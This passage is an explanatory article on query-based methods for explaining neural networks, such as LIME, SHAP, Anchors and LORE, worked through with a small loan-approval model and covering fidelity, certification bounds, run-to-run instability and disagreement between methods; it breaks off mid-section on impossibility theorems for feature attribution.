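# Explaining black-box neural networks with numbers: local explanations, global rules and concept tests

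## What does it mean to explain a network as a black box?

A neural network is a program that turns an input, such as the answers on a loan form, into an output, such as an approval or a refusal, by repeated multiplication and addition with a simple nonlinear step in between. The numbers it multiplies by are called weights. A training procedure, not a programmer, sets them by adjusting them over many examples until the outputs are close to the desired ones. The weights then stay fixed, so the trained network is a mathematical function, with one output for each input. Guidotti, Monreale and colleagues (2018), in *A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models*, write it as $b: \mathcal{X}^m \to \mathcal{Y}$, where $m$ is the number of input features (income, debt and so on) and $\mathcal{Y}$ is the set of possible outputs.

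Explaining a network means giving people an account of this function that they can follow. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, uses "black box" both for functions too complicated for any human to comprehend and for functions that a company keeps secret. Here the term has a narrower meaning, a model that an investigator studies only by choosing inputs and observing the outputs. A network whose weights anyone can download is still a black box to an investigator who doesn't examine them. Each chosen input, together with its output, is a query.

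### Why the weights are not already an explanation

A black-box explanation ignores the network's weights, even though they determine everything the network does. In *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, Lillicrap and Kording (2019) explain why having the weights helps less than one would expect. Fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects, but after training it has millions of weights. Researchers can inspect every weight, but nobody can say how the network tells a cat from a dog.

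Lillicrap and Kording argue that the missing element is compactness. Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, yet a player who follows three rules never loses. No such short list is known for Go, where any small set of rules leaves out a lot of information about how to play better. They expect networks that do complicated tasks to resemble Go, because most of what these networks have learned comes from a complicated world. This is a conjecture, and they allow that someone may yet find a compact language for describing trained networks. If it holds for a given network, no short statement will capture all of that network's behaviour, whether the investigator starts from the weights or from queries. Having many weights does not show that the conjecture holds, because a large network can compute a very simple function.

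### A loan model with a known answer

A simple function of that sort is a lender's model with three yes/no inputs, which record whether the applicant has a high income, low debt and a long credit history. All eight combinations are equally likely. The output is +1 for approval and −1 for refusal.

| High income | Low debt | Long credit history | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | yes | +1 |
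| yes | yes | no | +1 |
| yes | no | yes | −1 |
| yes | no | no | −1 |
| no | yes | yes | +1 |
| no | yes | no | −1 |
| no | no | yes | +1 |
| no | no | no | −1 |

In words: if income is high, the decision follows low debt; otherwise it follows credit history.

A very small network can compute this. Write $h$, $d$ and $c$ for the three inputs, with 1 for yes and 0 for no, and let the output be

$$2\max(0,\,h+d-1) + 2\max(0,\,c-h) - 1.$$

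The first maximum equals 1 only for applicants with high income and low debt, and the second only for applicants without high income who have a long history. The formula has so few weights that a patient reader can recover the rule from it. Multiplying everything inside the first maximum by 10 and changing the 2 in front of it to 0.2 changes the weights but leaves all eight outputs the same. Infinitely many sets of weights produce this table, including some with millions of entries that nobody could read. An investigator who works from queries cannot tell these sets apart, and for many purposes does not need to.

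### Access, scope and form

When discussing explanations, people often fail to distinguish between how an investigator accessed the model, how much of its behaviour the explanation covers, and what form the explanation takes.

Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) describe a scale of access in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*. Black-box access permits only queries. White-box access is full access to the system, including its weights, its activations (the intermediate values on the way to an output), its gradients (how fast the output changes as an input or a weight changes), and the freedom to train it further. Grey-box access is anything in between. A method that needs only queries is model-agnostic, meaning it works on any kind of model. An early example is TREPAN, which Craven and Shavlik described in the mid-1990s in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of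 Trained Networks*. It turns a network into a decision tree, a branching series of questions about the input. TREPAN uses the network only to answer queries, and Craven and Shavlik pointed out that it could also extract trees from other opaque systems.

Queries are also what outsiders can usually get. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) says that third parties often have only black-box access to the most advanced systems, at the developer's discretion. How much this limits an auditor seems to depend on the question. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, trained simulated auditors on small classifiers. More queries and more computing power helped more than deeper access when the task was to estimate the gap between a model's average predictions for two groups of people. Access to the internal layers was decisive for detecting a developer who had swapped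 in the model's response to a different input. These were synthetic classifiers, with five input features in the first task, so the order in which these resources ranked is more informative than the sizes of their effects.

An investigator with "queries only" access may be able to query at will or may have only a fixed set of past decisions. Guidotti and colleagues raise this distinction but set it aside because they found too little literature on it. It matters a good deal, because a log of past decisions on high-income applicants leaves the lower half of the loan table blank, while four chosen queries fill it in.

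A local explanation accounts for the output at or near one input, while a global explanation covers the model's behaviour over a whole range of inputs. *A Comprehensive Taxonomy for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Schwalbe and Finzel, 2021) gives "Why was this example classified as a car?" as an example of a local question. LIME and SHAP, two widely used methods that score each feature's contribution to a single prediction, are local. For an applicant with high income, low debt and a short history, "Approved because debt is low" is a correct local explanation, since changing the debt answer flips the decision and changing the history answer does not. The same explanation is false for an applicant without high income, because debt then has no effect. The scope of an explanation does not follow from the access used to produce it. TREPAN produces a global explanation from queries, while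 a gradient at one input is a local explanation that is normally computed with white-box access.

Explanations also differ in form, since they may be numbers or statements people can read. Bordt, Raidl and von Luxburg (2024), in *Rethinking Explainable Machine Learning as Applied Statistics*, treat explanation methods as statistics of functions. Each method takes in a function, often with a distribution of inputs and one particular input, and returns a few numbers. As they define it, such a statistic has an interpretation only if it makes an ordinary question precise and is clearly linked to that question. An error rate on new cases meets this definition. In their view, feature attributions, lists of numbers that are supposed to measure each feature's contribution, do not, because different attribution methods give very different answers to the question of which features are important. This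 argument shows that the methods do not all measure the same thing, but each may still measure something definite.

The loan model shows how an exact number can mislead. Someone who predicts the decision from income alone, guessing approval whenever income is high, is right on four rows of eight, no better than a coin toss. Income still matters, because it determines which of the other two answers counts, but a reader who saw only the 50% would naturally conclude that it doesn't. A statement like "The model rewards financial prudence" has the opposite weakness. It is easy to understand, but no query could refute it. An auditor wants a statement with a number that measures how often the statement holds.

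### Fidelity and accuracy

The usual number of this kind is fidelity. A surrogate is a simpler model trained to imitate the black box, and its fidelity is the share of inputs on which the two give the same output, under a stated probability distribution called the reference distribution. That distribution is part of the claim. The surrogate "approve whoever has low debt" matches the model on six of the eight loan rows, so its fidelity is 75% if all rows are equally likely. If 90% of applicants have high incomes and the other two answers stay evenly split, fidelity rises to 95%, although neither the model nor the surrogate has changed. If only 10% have high incomes, it is 55%.

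Craven and Shavlik defined accuracy as the percentage of test cases that a model classifies correctly, and fidelity as the percentage on which a tree extracted from a network agrees with that network. Either measure can be higher than the other. On a heart-disease data set, their extracted tree agreed with the network on 94.1% of cases and with the correct diagnosis on 81.8%. On a set of DNA sequences, the tree agreed with the network on 85.7% of cases and was correct on 87.6%.

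A surrogate can imitate a bad model perfectly. If applicants repay exactly when they have a long credit history, the loan model is right on six of the eight rows. A surrogate that copies the model's rule then has 100% fidelity and 75% accuracy, while one that approves exactly the applicants with a long history has 75% fidelity and 100% accuracy. The second surrogate is a better guide to lending, but an auditor looking for the model's faults needs the first because it reproduces them.

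In *Faithful to What?*, Eshbaugh (2025) measured the same gap for networks that predict quantities, using $R^2$, the share of the variation in one set of numbers that another set accounts for. A perfect score is 1. On medical insurance costs, a linear surrogate scored 0.92 against the network's predictions but only 0.67 against the actual costs. The network scored 0.87 on the actual costs, and a linear model trained directly on the data scored 0.78. So the surrogate closely tracked the network but predicted costs worse than an equally simple model trained without the network. This is one small network on one data set, but it shows that a surrogate can have high fidelity without matching the network's accuracy.

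A single fidelity figure can also hide where the surrogate fails. If a lender's network refuses 95 applicants in 100, a surrogate that always refuses has 95% fidelity but gives no information about approvals. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of ways to evaluate explanations, lists measures that compute fidelity separately for each output class or rule.

An explanation can also match a black box's outputs without giving its reasons. Suppose that in a pool of loan applicants, everyone with low debt also has a long credit history, and everyone else has neither. The rule "approve whoever has low debt" now has perfect fidelity, even though the model's decision depends on history alone for applicants without high income. *How do I fool you?* (2019) makes the general point that when features are correlated, an explanation can match the black box while using entirely different features. Rudin's example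 is COMPAS, a proprietary score that US courts use to predict reoffending. Journalists at ProPublica fitted a linear model that included race and concluded that the score depended on race. Rudin objects that, because age and criminal history correlate with race in the data, such a model could fit well even if COMPAS made no use of race beyond those correlations. An investigator who can query the loan model freely can solve this problem by submitting applicants with only low debt or only a long history, which the pool does not contain.

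Rudin goes further and argues that explanations of black boxes "must be wrong", because an explanation with perfect fidelity would equal the original model, and nobody would need the original. This argument is persuasive for a function with no short description, but less so for a huge network that happens to compute the loan rule. In that case a perfect, readable surrogate exists, and finding it would be a discovery about the network. It would then be easy to follow Rudin's advice and use the simple rule instead. Her practical worry applies in either case. If explanations agree with the network 90% of the time, a tenth of them are wrong, and someone reading one can't tell whether it is among them.

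### What it takes to certify a claim

To certify a claim about a model is to establish it by proof, or with a stated error bound and confidence under stated assumptions.

Claims about the loan model are easy to prove with queries, because eight queries cover every possible input. With 30 yes/no inputs, covering every input takes more than a billion queries, and with 100 it is infeasible. More generally, Casper and colleagues state that a finite number of queries gives no guarantee about a black box without additional assumptions. In the loan case, the assumption is that the eight rows are the only possible inputs. Refuting a claim takes much less work, since one refused applicant with low debt disproves "the model approves everyone with low debt".

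A statistical bound is a weaker guarantee than a proof. Suppose an investigator fixes a rule in advance and then draws $n$ inputs independently from the reference distribution. If the rule disagrees with the model on more than a share $\varepsilon$ of inputs, the chance that it matches all $n$ of the model's answers is less than $(1-\varepsilon)^n$. For $\varepsilon = 0.05$ and $n = 59$, that chance is below 5%. So 59 agreements out of 59 establish a fidelity of at least 95%, with 95% confidence, however many input variables the model has. An investigator who searches for a rule among many candidates needs more queries, because one of them may fit by luck. Multiplying the chance of a lucky fit by the number of candidates accounts for this, and a million candidates raise the requirement from 59 queries to 328.

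Ozaki, Confalonieri and colleagues (2024), in *Extracting PAC Decision Trees from Black Box Binary Classifiers*, seek a "probably approximately correct" (PAC) guarantee of this form for trees extracted from language models, namely that fidelity is at least $1-\varepsilon$ with probability at least $1-\delta$. They assume that one of the candidate trees exactly matches the model's behaviour, which is a strong assumption for a large network. Every such bound also requires that the draws are independent, that the model stays the same between queries, and that the developer passes on its real answers. Even then, the bound applies only to average fidelity. In the pool where 90% of applicants have high incomes, "approve whoever has low debt" has 95% fidelity overall but matches the model only half the time for the other 10%.

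Anything short of this is suggestive evidence, such as a dozen hand-picked applicants, a plot that looks sensible, or an attribution that matches a loan officer's intuition. It can help an investigator decide what to test next, and much of what is presented as explanation in practice is evidence of this kind.

A claim can be certified even if it covers only part of the model. "Any applicant with low debt and a long credit history gets approval" applies to two rows of the loan table, so two queries are enough to prove it. It is short enough to put in an audit report, but it leaves out the role of income. The full rule is barely longer. Which methods can recover the full rule, or a checked part of it, from queries alone?

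## How do local explanations produce their numbers?

The best-known query-based methods give local explanations instead of the full rule, because a function too complicated to summarise as a whole may still be simple near one point. Here that point is the loan applicant who answers "yes" to high income, low debt and a long credit history. The model approves this applicant. It would refuse if only the debt answer changed, but would still approve if only the income answer or only the credit history answer changed.

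### LIME: a linear model fitted to nearby queries

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations). It fits a simple surrogate to the black box's outputs around one input, in four steps:

1. Describe the input $x$ as a list $x'$ of yes/no components that a person can recognise, such as the presence of each word in a text or of each patch in an image.
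2. Switch off randomly chosen components to make perturbed copies, and query the black box on each copy.
3. Give each copy $z$ a weight that falls with its distance $D(x,z)$ from the original, $\pi_x(z)=\exp(-D(x,z)^2/\sigma^2)$. The kernel width $\sigma$ sets how fast the weight falls.
4. Fit a linear model with at most $K$ components to the weighted outputs, and report its coefficients.

In symbols, the explanation is

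$$\xi(x)=\arg\min_{g\in G}\ \sum_{z}\pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z)-g(z')\bigr)^2+\Omega(g),$$

where $f$ is the black box, $G$ is the set of linear models, $z'$ is the yes/no description of the copy $z$, and $\Omega$ penalises complexity. Ribeiro and colleagues make the penalty infinite beyond $K$ components, so $K$ is a hard limit. Finding the best $K$ components exactly is intractable. They therefore pick $K$ of them with the lasso, a regression technique that pushes small coefficients to zero, and then refit the weights by least squares. With 5,000 copies, explaining one prediction of a 1,000-tree random forest took under three seconds on a laptop, and explaining one prediction of Google's Inception image network took about ten minutes.

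In one of their examples, a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism" was right on 94% of held-out posts, but LIME gave high weights to "Posting", "Host" and "Re", words with no bearing on either subject. These weights led the researchers to check the training data, which confirmed the fault. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training posts, and 99% of those belonged to the atheism class.

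The loan model has only eight possible inputs, so LIME can use all of them instead of a random sample. Let $H$, $D$ and $C$ stand for income, debt and history. If we code yes as +1 and no as −1 and weight all rows equally, the best linear fit is $\tfrac12 D+\tfrac12 C$, so debt scores 0.5, history 0.5 and income 0. Each coefficient is half the difference between the model's average outputs for "yes" and "no" answers to that question. For debt these averages are +0.5 and −0.5, and for income they are both 0.

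The fit is exact on the four rows where the debt and history answers agree. On the other four it returns 0, which is neither an approval nor a refusal. Its $R^2$ is 0.5, so the linear surrogate misses half of the variation in the decisions. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that a faithful linear explanation may not exist if the model is highly non-linear even close to the input, and they suggest showing users an estimate of the fit. That seems essential, since users can't tell from the scores 0.5, 0.5 and 0 how poor this fit is.

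### SHAP: averaging over orders of revelation

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, used the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a payoff among players who earned it together. In SHAP (Shapley additive explanations), the players are the input features, and the payoff is the gap between the model's output at $x$ and its average output.

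Applying the rule requires a number $v(S)$ for the model's output when only the features in a set $S$ are "present". A network generally can't run with blanks in its input, so SHAP fills in the absent features from the reference distribution and averages the outputs. The score of feature $i$ is then

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq F\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr],$$

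where $F$ is the set of all features. An equivalent recipe is to reveal the applicant's answers one at a time, note how far each answer moves the expected output, and average over all possible orders. With all eight loan rows equally likely, the expected output starts at 0 and ends at +1:

| Order of revelation | Income | Debt | History |
|---|---|---|---|
| income, debt, history | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| income, history, debt | 0 | 1 | 0 |
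| debt, income, history | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| debt, history, income | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| history, income, debt | −0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| history, debt, income | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| **Average (SHAP)** | **0** | **0.75** | **0.25** |

History scores 0.25, although changing history alone can't alter this decision. All of that credit comes from orders that reveal history before income, when the applicant's income might still turn out to be low and history might still matter. So a SHAP score measures how much an answer shifts the expectation of someone who knows the reference distribution and perhaps some of the other answers, not what would happen if the applicant changed that answer. Income scores 0 because a gain in one order cancels a loss in another, so the 0 doesn't mean income is irrelevant.

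The difference from LIME's scores has an exact source. With the answers coded +1 and −1, the whole loan model is

$$\tfrac12 D+\tfrac12 C+\tfrac12 HD-\tfrac12 HC.$$

LIME with equal weights keeps the first two terms and drops the products. SHAP splits each product equally between its two features. This adds 0.25 to debt and subtracts 0.25 from history. Income doesn't change, because it gains 0.25 from one product and loses 0.25 from the other.

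Lundberg and Lee justify the Shapley formula with a uniqueness theorem. Among explanations that give each feature one additive score, only this formula has all three of these properties: the scores sum to the gap between the output and the baseline, features marked as missing score zero, and a feature's score never falls when the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much in every combination of features. LIME with its usual weights can violate the first or third property. But the theorem applies only after someone chooses how to fill in absent features, and that choice can change every score.

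Computing the formula exactly takes a value $v(S)$ for every set of features, which means 8 sets for three features and twice as many for each feature added. One shortcut is to sample random orders and random fill-ins. Lundberg and Lee's own shortcut, Kernel SHAP, is a weighted linear regression like LIME's, with weights that depend only on how many of the $M$ features are present:

$$\pi(z')=\frac{M-1}{\binom{M}{|z'|}\,|z'|\,(M-|z'|)}.$$

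The empty set and the full set have infinite weight, which forces the regression to match the average output and the actual output exactly. With three features, every other set has weight 1/3, and the regression reproduces 0, 0.75 and 0.25. For larger models, Kernel SHAP samples both the sets and the background rows used for the fill-ins, so its output is an estimate.

### Anchors and LORE: rules instead of scores

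A list of scores doesn't indicate which other inputs it applies to. In the review "This movie is not bad", LIME may give "not" a positive weight, and a reader could wrongly carry that over to "not good". Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018), in *Anchors*, call this the problem of unclear coverage and return an if-then rule instead. An anchor is a rule $A$ that holds for the input $x$ and whose precision is at least a threshold $\tau$:

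$$\mathrm{prec}(A)=\Pr\nolimits_{z\sim\mathcal D(\cdot\mid A)}\bigl[f(z)=f(x)\bigr]\ \ge\ \tau.$$

Here $\mathcal D(\cdot\mid A)$ is the distribution of perturbed inputs that satisfy the rule. The method can only estimate precision from queries, so it requires $\Pr[\mathrm{prec}(A)\ge\tau]\ge 1-\delta$. Among the rules that pass, it searches for the one with the highest coverage.

The search starts from an empty rule and adds one condition at a time, keeping the ten most precise candidates at each stage. To save queries, it uses a bandit algorithm, a procedure for finding the best of several slot machines by playing them selectively. The algorithm computes a confidence interval for each candidate's precision. It uses the next queries to test the candidate that currently looks most precise and the other candidate with the highest upper limit, until the intervals show that the second is at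 most 0.1 more precise than the first. A candidate becomes an anchor once the lower limit of its interval exceeds $\tau$. Ribeiro and colleagues set $\tau$ to 0.95 and $\delta$ to 0.05.

For the loan applicant, "low debt" alone has precision 3/4, because the model rejects low-debt applicants who have neither a high income nor a long history. The rules "high income and low debt" and "low debt and long history" both have precision 1. Each has coverage 1/4, so they tie, and the search keeps the one it finds first. Income is a condition in one of these rules even though LIME and SHAP both score it 0.

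To test anchors, Ribeiro and colleagues simulated a user who applies each explanation to unseen cases, using three tabular data sets and three types of model. The user's predictions were right 93.4% to 99.7% of the time with anchors, and 65.7% to 81.0% of the time with LIME, which was applied to every case regardless of distance. The anchors' precision was this high because they applied to few cases, with average coverage between 1.1% and 28.6%. When the researchers tuned a cut-off so that LIME matched the anchors' precision, neither method had consistently higher coverage. The anchors' lowest average precision (93.4%) and coverage (1.1%) both came from explaining a neural network that predicted reoffending. That precision is below the 95% threshold, which can happen because the guarantee concerns perturbed inputs and the test used real ones.

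In one study, 26 students tried to predict the answers of a system that answers questions about a picture. Their predictions were right 61.5% of the time with no explanation, 57.5% with one LIME explanation and 93.0% with one anchor. They made predictions on far more of the questions with LIME (71.5%) than with an anchor (31.9%). On an income data set, users who had seen two explanations did slightly better with LIME (89.9% right) than with anchors (87.4%).

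Anchors need more conditions near a decision boundary. When a model gave one person a 57% chance of earning over $50,000, the anchor had nine conditions, including country, race, marital status and occupation, and covered almost nobody else.

*Local Rule-Based Explanations of Black Box Decision Systems* (Guidotti, Pedreschi and colleagues, 2018) introduces LORE, which also gives the changes that would reverse the decision. LORE generates neighbours of $x$ with a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly mutates and recombines candidate inputs and keeps the best. Half of the search favours neighbours with the same output as $x$, and half favours neighbours with the opposite output. LORE then fits a decision tree to the neighbours and extracts the path that $x$ follows, along with the paths to the opposite outcome on which $x$ fails the fewest conditions. For the loan applicant, the first path could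 be "if income is high and debt is low, approve", and the counterfactual could be "if income is high and debt is high, refuse". The counterfactual shows that a change in debt alone would reverse the decision, which the SHAP scores blur.

Guidotti and colleagues report that LORE's trees agreed closely with the black box on the generated neighbours, scoring 0.99 out of 1 on both the COMPAS reoffending data and a German credit data set. This score probably overstates the agreement, because the trees had learned from those same neighbours. In a harder test, 94.2% of the trees for COMPAS cases and 92.5% of those for credit cases reproduced the black box's decision for the input they were meant to explain, while the rest explained a decision the black box had not made.

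### What the user has to choose

Each of these numbers depends on settings that are rarely reported with it. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) traces attribution methods to five choices. Two, a path through input space and a rule for passing scores backwards through a network, apply mostly to methods with white-box access. The other three also matter for black-box methods: what it means for a feature to be absent, what the input is compared with, and which perturbed inputs count as close to the original.

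Nearness matters most for LIME. If every changed answer halves a loan row's weight, debt's score rises from 0.5 to 0.67 and history's falls to 0.33. If every changed answer divides the weight by 16, the scores are 0.94 and 0.06. As the neighbourhood shrinks further, they approach 1 and 0, which matches the effect of single changes. $R^2$ also rises as the neighbourhood shrinks, from 0.5 to 0.56, then to 0.89 and towards 1. No width is correct in itself, because a smaller neighbourhood gives a better fit but an explanation that covers little beyond the applicant.

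For SHAP the main choice is how to fill in the absent answers. The applicant and the eight decisions are the same in every row of this table:

| Source of the absent answers | Income | Debt | History |
|---|---|---|---|
| All eight rows, equally likely | 0 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| A pool with 90% high incomes | 0 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| A pool with 10% high incomes | 0 | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| One applicant with three "no" answers | 0 | 1 | 1 |
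| The average answer, halfway between yes and no | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |

Lundberg and Lee offer the last option, inserting average values, as an approximation for models that are close to linear. It saves queries, but here it means giving the network an applicant with half a high income, so the result depends on how the network handles inputs that no applicant can have. With $h$, $d$ and $c$ as 0/1 answers, the network $1-2\max(0,h-d)-2\max(0,1-h-c)$ makes the same decisions as the original loan network for all eight possible applicants. But filling in average values now gives income a score of −0.5, debt 0.5 and history 0, so the income score has the opposite sign from the one for the original network.

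Correlated features also complicate the calculation. Lundberg and Lee define SHAP values by conditional filling, which draws the absent answers only from people who share the applicant's known answers. To make the computation practical, they assume that the features are independent, which amounts to marginal filling, or drawing the absent answers from everyone. Sarpong and Commey note that in general the two methods agree only when the features are independent.

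In the earlier pool, low debt and long history always occur together. Suppose that half the applicants have both and that income is independent of them. Marginal filling still gives debt 0.75 and history 0.25, because it also queries the model on applicants who have only one of the two. Conditional filling gives each 0.5, because in this pool knowing one feature reveals the other. Marginal filling seems the better choice for an auditor who wants to know what the model responds to, as long as the auditor cares how it behaves on unusual applicants with only one of the two features.

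How the features are encoded also changes the explanation. Recoding the loan answers from 0/1 to +1/−1 doubles every distance. If the kernel width stays the same, a changed answer then divides a row's weight by 16 instead of 2, and debt's share of LIME's total score rises from 67% to 94%.

Patel (2026), in *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, measured a more realistic case. Patel trained a random forest to predict income from US census data, froze it, and then replaced each person's age in its input with the midpoint of an age band. Patel tested six banding schemes, which used 3, 5 or 10 bands of two kinds, on the same 120 people. Patel also reran each explainer on the unbanded data to measure how much its scores vary by chance. Banding changed Kernel SHAP's age score by more than this chance variation in all six schemes, by a median factor of between 2.4 and 59. It changed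 LIME's age score by more than chance in only two, largely because LIME was 2.5 to 4.6 times less consistent than Kernel SHAP from run to run.

Banding the ages changed the forest's predicted class for at most 5.8% of people. Yet 45% to 94% of people, depending on the banding scheme, had a large change in Kernel SHAP's age score with no change of class. Rankings hardly moved, and the top three features stayed the same for the typical person. This suggests that the order of the features is safer to rely on than the size of their scores, at least for this forest and this feature. Patel adds that, for Kernel SHAP, banding the ages is mathematically the same as explaining the original forest at a slightly different input against a slightly different background, and that is why the scores moved.

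### Running the same method twice

Even with every setting fixed, two runs of LIME or Kernel SHAP can differ because both methods normally rely on random samples. *Green LIME* (2025) describes this instability as the most frequent criticism of LIME. If LIME draws random rows for the loan model instead of using all eight, the standard deviation of the debt and history scores between runs is about 0.07 with 100 rows and about 0.01 with 5,000. A perfectly linear black box would give the same coefficients from any sufficiently varied sample, so the noise comes from the part of the model that the linear surrogate does not capture. More queries reduce the noise but do not make the surrogate fit the model any better. If the user asks for only the single most important feature, debt and history are tied, so the one LIME reports depends on the random sample.

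Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, found the same kind of reshuffling in practice. They explained several types of model on four data sets, each time with five different random samples of 100 background rows, a sample size common in SHAP's tutorials. For one confidently refused applicant in the German credit data, the first two runs explained the same network's prediction with top-three lists that had no feature in common. The first run ranked credit amount, existing credit lines and loan duration highest, and the second ranked savings, checking account status and credit history highest.

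Summarising the background with cluster centres made the runs more consistent, but the scores could differ sharply from those computed with the full training data. This is expected if the background helps define what the scores measure, because compressing it then changes what they measure. Hwang and colleagues could not fully control Kernel SHAP's random choice of feature sets, so some of the variation may come from that choice rather than from the background rows.

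*Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) reports a more reassuring variance of 0.007 when Kernel SHAP was rerun on one model, compared with 0.145, roughly twenty times as much, between different models trained for the same task. The two findings are compatible because, as Hwang and colleagues point out, distances between whole score lists can look small while the order at the top changes. Near-ties like the one in the loan model make such changes easy, and an applicant who receives only the top three reasons sees their order but not the variance.

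The simple remedy is to repeat the run and report how much the scores vary. *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability* (2026) uses 50 runs for each of 50 cases to estimate a distribution for every score. This takes many queries. A single run of one of Hwang and colleagues' set-ups, with 9,000 test cases, took about 24 hours on a data-centre graphics processor.

Researchers also use "stability" to mean that similar inputs should get similar explanations. *ABLE* (2025), which proposes another local method, includes both senses in its definition. Agreement between reruns is desirable, but agreement between similar inputs can be a fault. If the loan applicant's income changes from high to low, SHAP correctly swaps the scores for debt and history, from 0.75 and 0.25 to 0.25 and 0.75, because the model's decision now depends on history rather than debt.

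### When the methods disagree

More sampling doesn't remove disagreement between methods, because the methods estimate different quantities. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists. Of these, 22 almost always used several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods conflict. Nearly all of the data scientists thought raw scores from different methods couldn't be compared. They considered methods to disagree when the top features, the order of features, or the signs differed.

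Krishna and colleagues then compared LIME, Kernel SHAP and four methods that need gradients. They used sample sizes large enough for the scores to settle, or well above those recommended, so sampling noise explains little of the disagreement they found. For a neural network trained on the COMPAS data, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods had negative rank correlations on several defendants, meaning that features one method ranked high tended to rank low in the other. Disagreement was worse for a network that classified news stories, where most pairs of methods gave the same rank to less than 10% of the top 11 words.

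On photographs, however, LIME and Kernel SHAP agreed closely, with a rank correlation of 0.90 and 95% of their top features in common. Both scored the same image patches, which may explain part of the agreement. The gradient methods scored individual pixels, and the correlation between two of them was 0.001. So how much the methods disagree depends heavily on what counts as a feature.

When the researchers showed practitioners conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on, 86% of the responses were either an arbitrary rule of thumb, such as choosing a favourite method, or an admission of not knowing. In the loan model, LIME with equal weights ranks debt and history equal, SHAP ranks debt first, and one anchor is based on income. All three are correct, but LIME gives the best linear summary, SHAP the average shift in expectation, and the anchor a sufficient condition for approval.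 This suggests that users could better settle such conflicts by deciding which of these they need. Sarpong and Commey take a similar view, and cite an impossibility theorem by Bilodeau and colleagues as a reason not to expect any one attribution method to have every desirable property.

### Attempts at a closer local fit

Much recent work keeps LIME's general plan and tries to improve the fit by changing which points are queried, the form of the surrogate, or both. *ABLE* builds its local model from pairs of points near the decision boundary, and *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (2026) replaces the linear surrogate with a tree-shaped neural network.

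*Beyond Linear Surrogates* (Shrestha, Dubey and Liu, 2025) introduces HF-LIME, which changes both LIME's sampling and its surrogate. Standard LIME samples widely and gives distant copies low weights, which wastes many of its queries. HF-LIME picks a random direction from $x$ and a random distance, with probabilities chosen so that the samples already follow the weighting. An earlier method, LEMON, introduced this sampling but kept the linear surrogate. HF-LIME fits a sum of hinge functions, each of which is zero on one side of a threshold and a straight line on the other, so the surrogate can bend.

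Shrestha and colleagues compared the three methods on five tabular data sets, with three types of black box and six kernel widths. They measured the typical error (root mean square) between the surrogate's and the black box's predicted probabilities on 50,000 fresh samples around each input. On average, HF-LIME's error was 64.8% lower than LIME's and 32% lower than LEMON's. LEMON's error was already 47% lower than LIME's, so much of the improvement came from better sampling alone. But for a neural network on breast cancer data at LIME's default kernel width, LEMON had the lowest error, at 0.228, compared with 0.287 for HF-LIME and 0.985 for LIME.

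Width affected the error at least as much as the choice of method did. For a neural network on wine data, LIME's error rose from 0.064 at the narrowest setting to 0.811 at the widest, and HF-LIME's rose from 0.008 to 0.203. An error of 0.8 on a probability between 0 and 1 makes a surrogate useless. Shrestha and colleagues add that LIME's default width is too large to be truly local. Anyone who runs LIME with default settings should therefore check the fit before reading the coefficients.

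These results show that the surrogate predicts better, but the experiments did not test whether people can read it or whether its feature scores are more accurate. On the loan model, a surrogate that fits all eight rows exactly must contain the products $HD$ and $HC$, which a list with one number per feature cannot show separately. HF-LIME can report interactions as separate entries, which keeps the information but makes the list longer. Converting them to one score per feature requires a rule for dividing each interaction among its features, such as SHAP's equal split, and the scores then depend on that rule as well as on the model.

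## What can be concluded from a local explanation?

People usually consult an attribution to answer a what-if question. A refused applicant wants to know what to change, and an auditor wants to know whether changing one answer would change the decision. Attribution scores can be misleading when read as answers to such questions, as the earlier example of SHAP's 0.25 for the loan applicant's credit history shows.

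Suppose a second lender grades applicants with the formula $0.75D+0.25C$, again with yes coded as +1 and no as −1. For this applicant the two models have the same output and the same SHAP scores, but they respond differently to changes:

| | Loan model | Second lender |
|---|---|---|
| Output for this applicant | 1 | 1 |
| SHAP scores for income, debt, history | 0, 0.75, 0.25 | 0, 0.75, 0.25 |
| Output if only debt changes | −1 | −0.5 |
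| Output if only history changes | 1 | 0.5 |

A reader who has only the output and the scores can't tell the two lenders apart, and so can't tell whether history matters for this applicant.

### Why some attributions can do no better than guessing

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that the same ambiguity affects every attribution method that satisfies completeness and linearity, if the models are flexible enough. Completeness, the first property in Lundberg and Lee's theorem, means that the scores add up to the difference between the output and its average over the reference distribution $\mu$, which Bilodeau and colleagues call the baseline.

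Linearity applies to models without interactions, which have the form $f(x)=f_1(x_1)+\dots+f_p(x_p)$. It requires each feature $j$ to get the score that the method would give it if $f_j$ were the whole model. SHAP has both properties, as does Integrated Gradients, a white-box method that averages gradients along a straight path from a baseline input to $x$. LIME is not complete, so the theorem does not cover it.

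For a model without interactions, only one score satisfies the two properties, $\phi_j=f_j(x_j)-\mathbb{E}[f_j(X_j)]$. This is the height of the curve $f_j$ at $x_j$ minus its average height, so it does not show whether the curve is rising or falling there.

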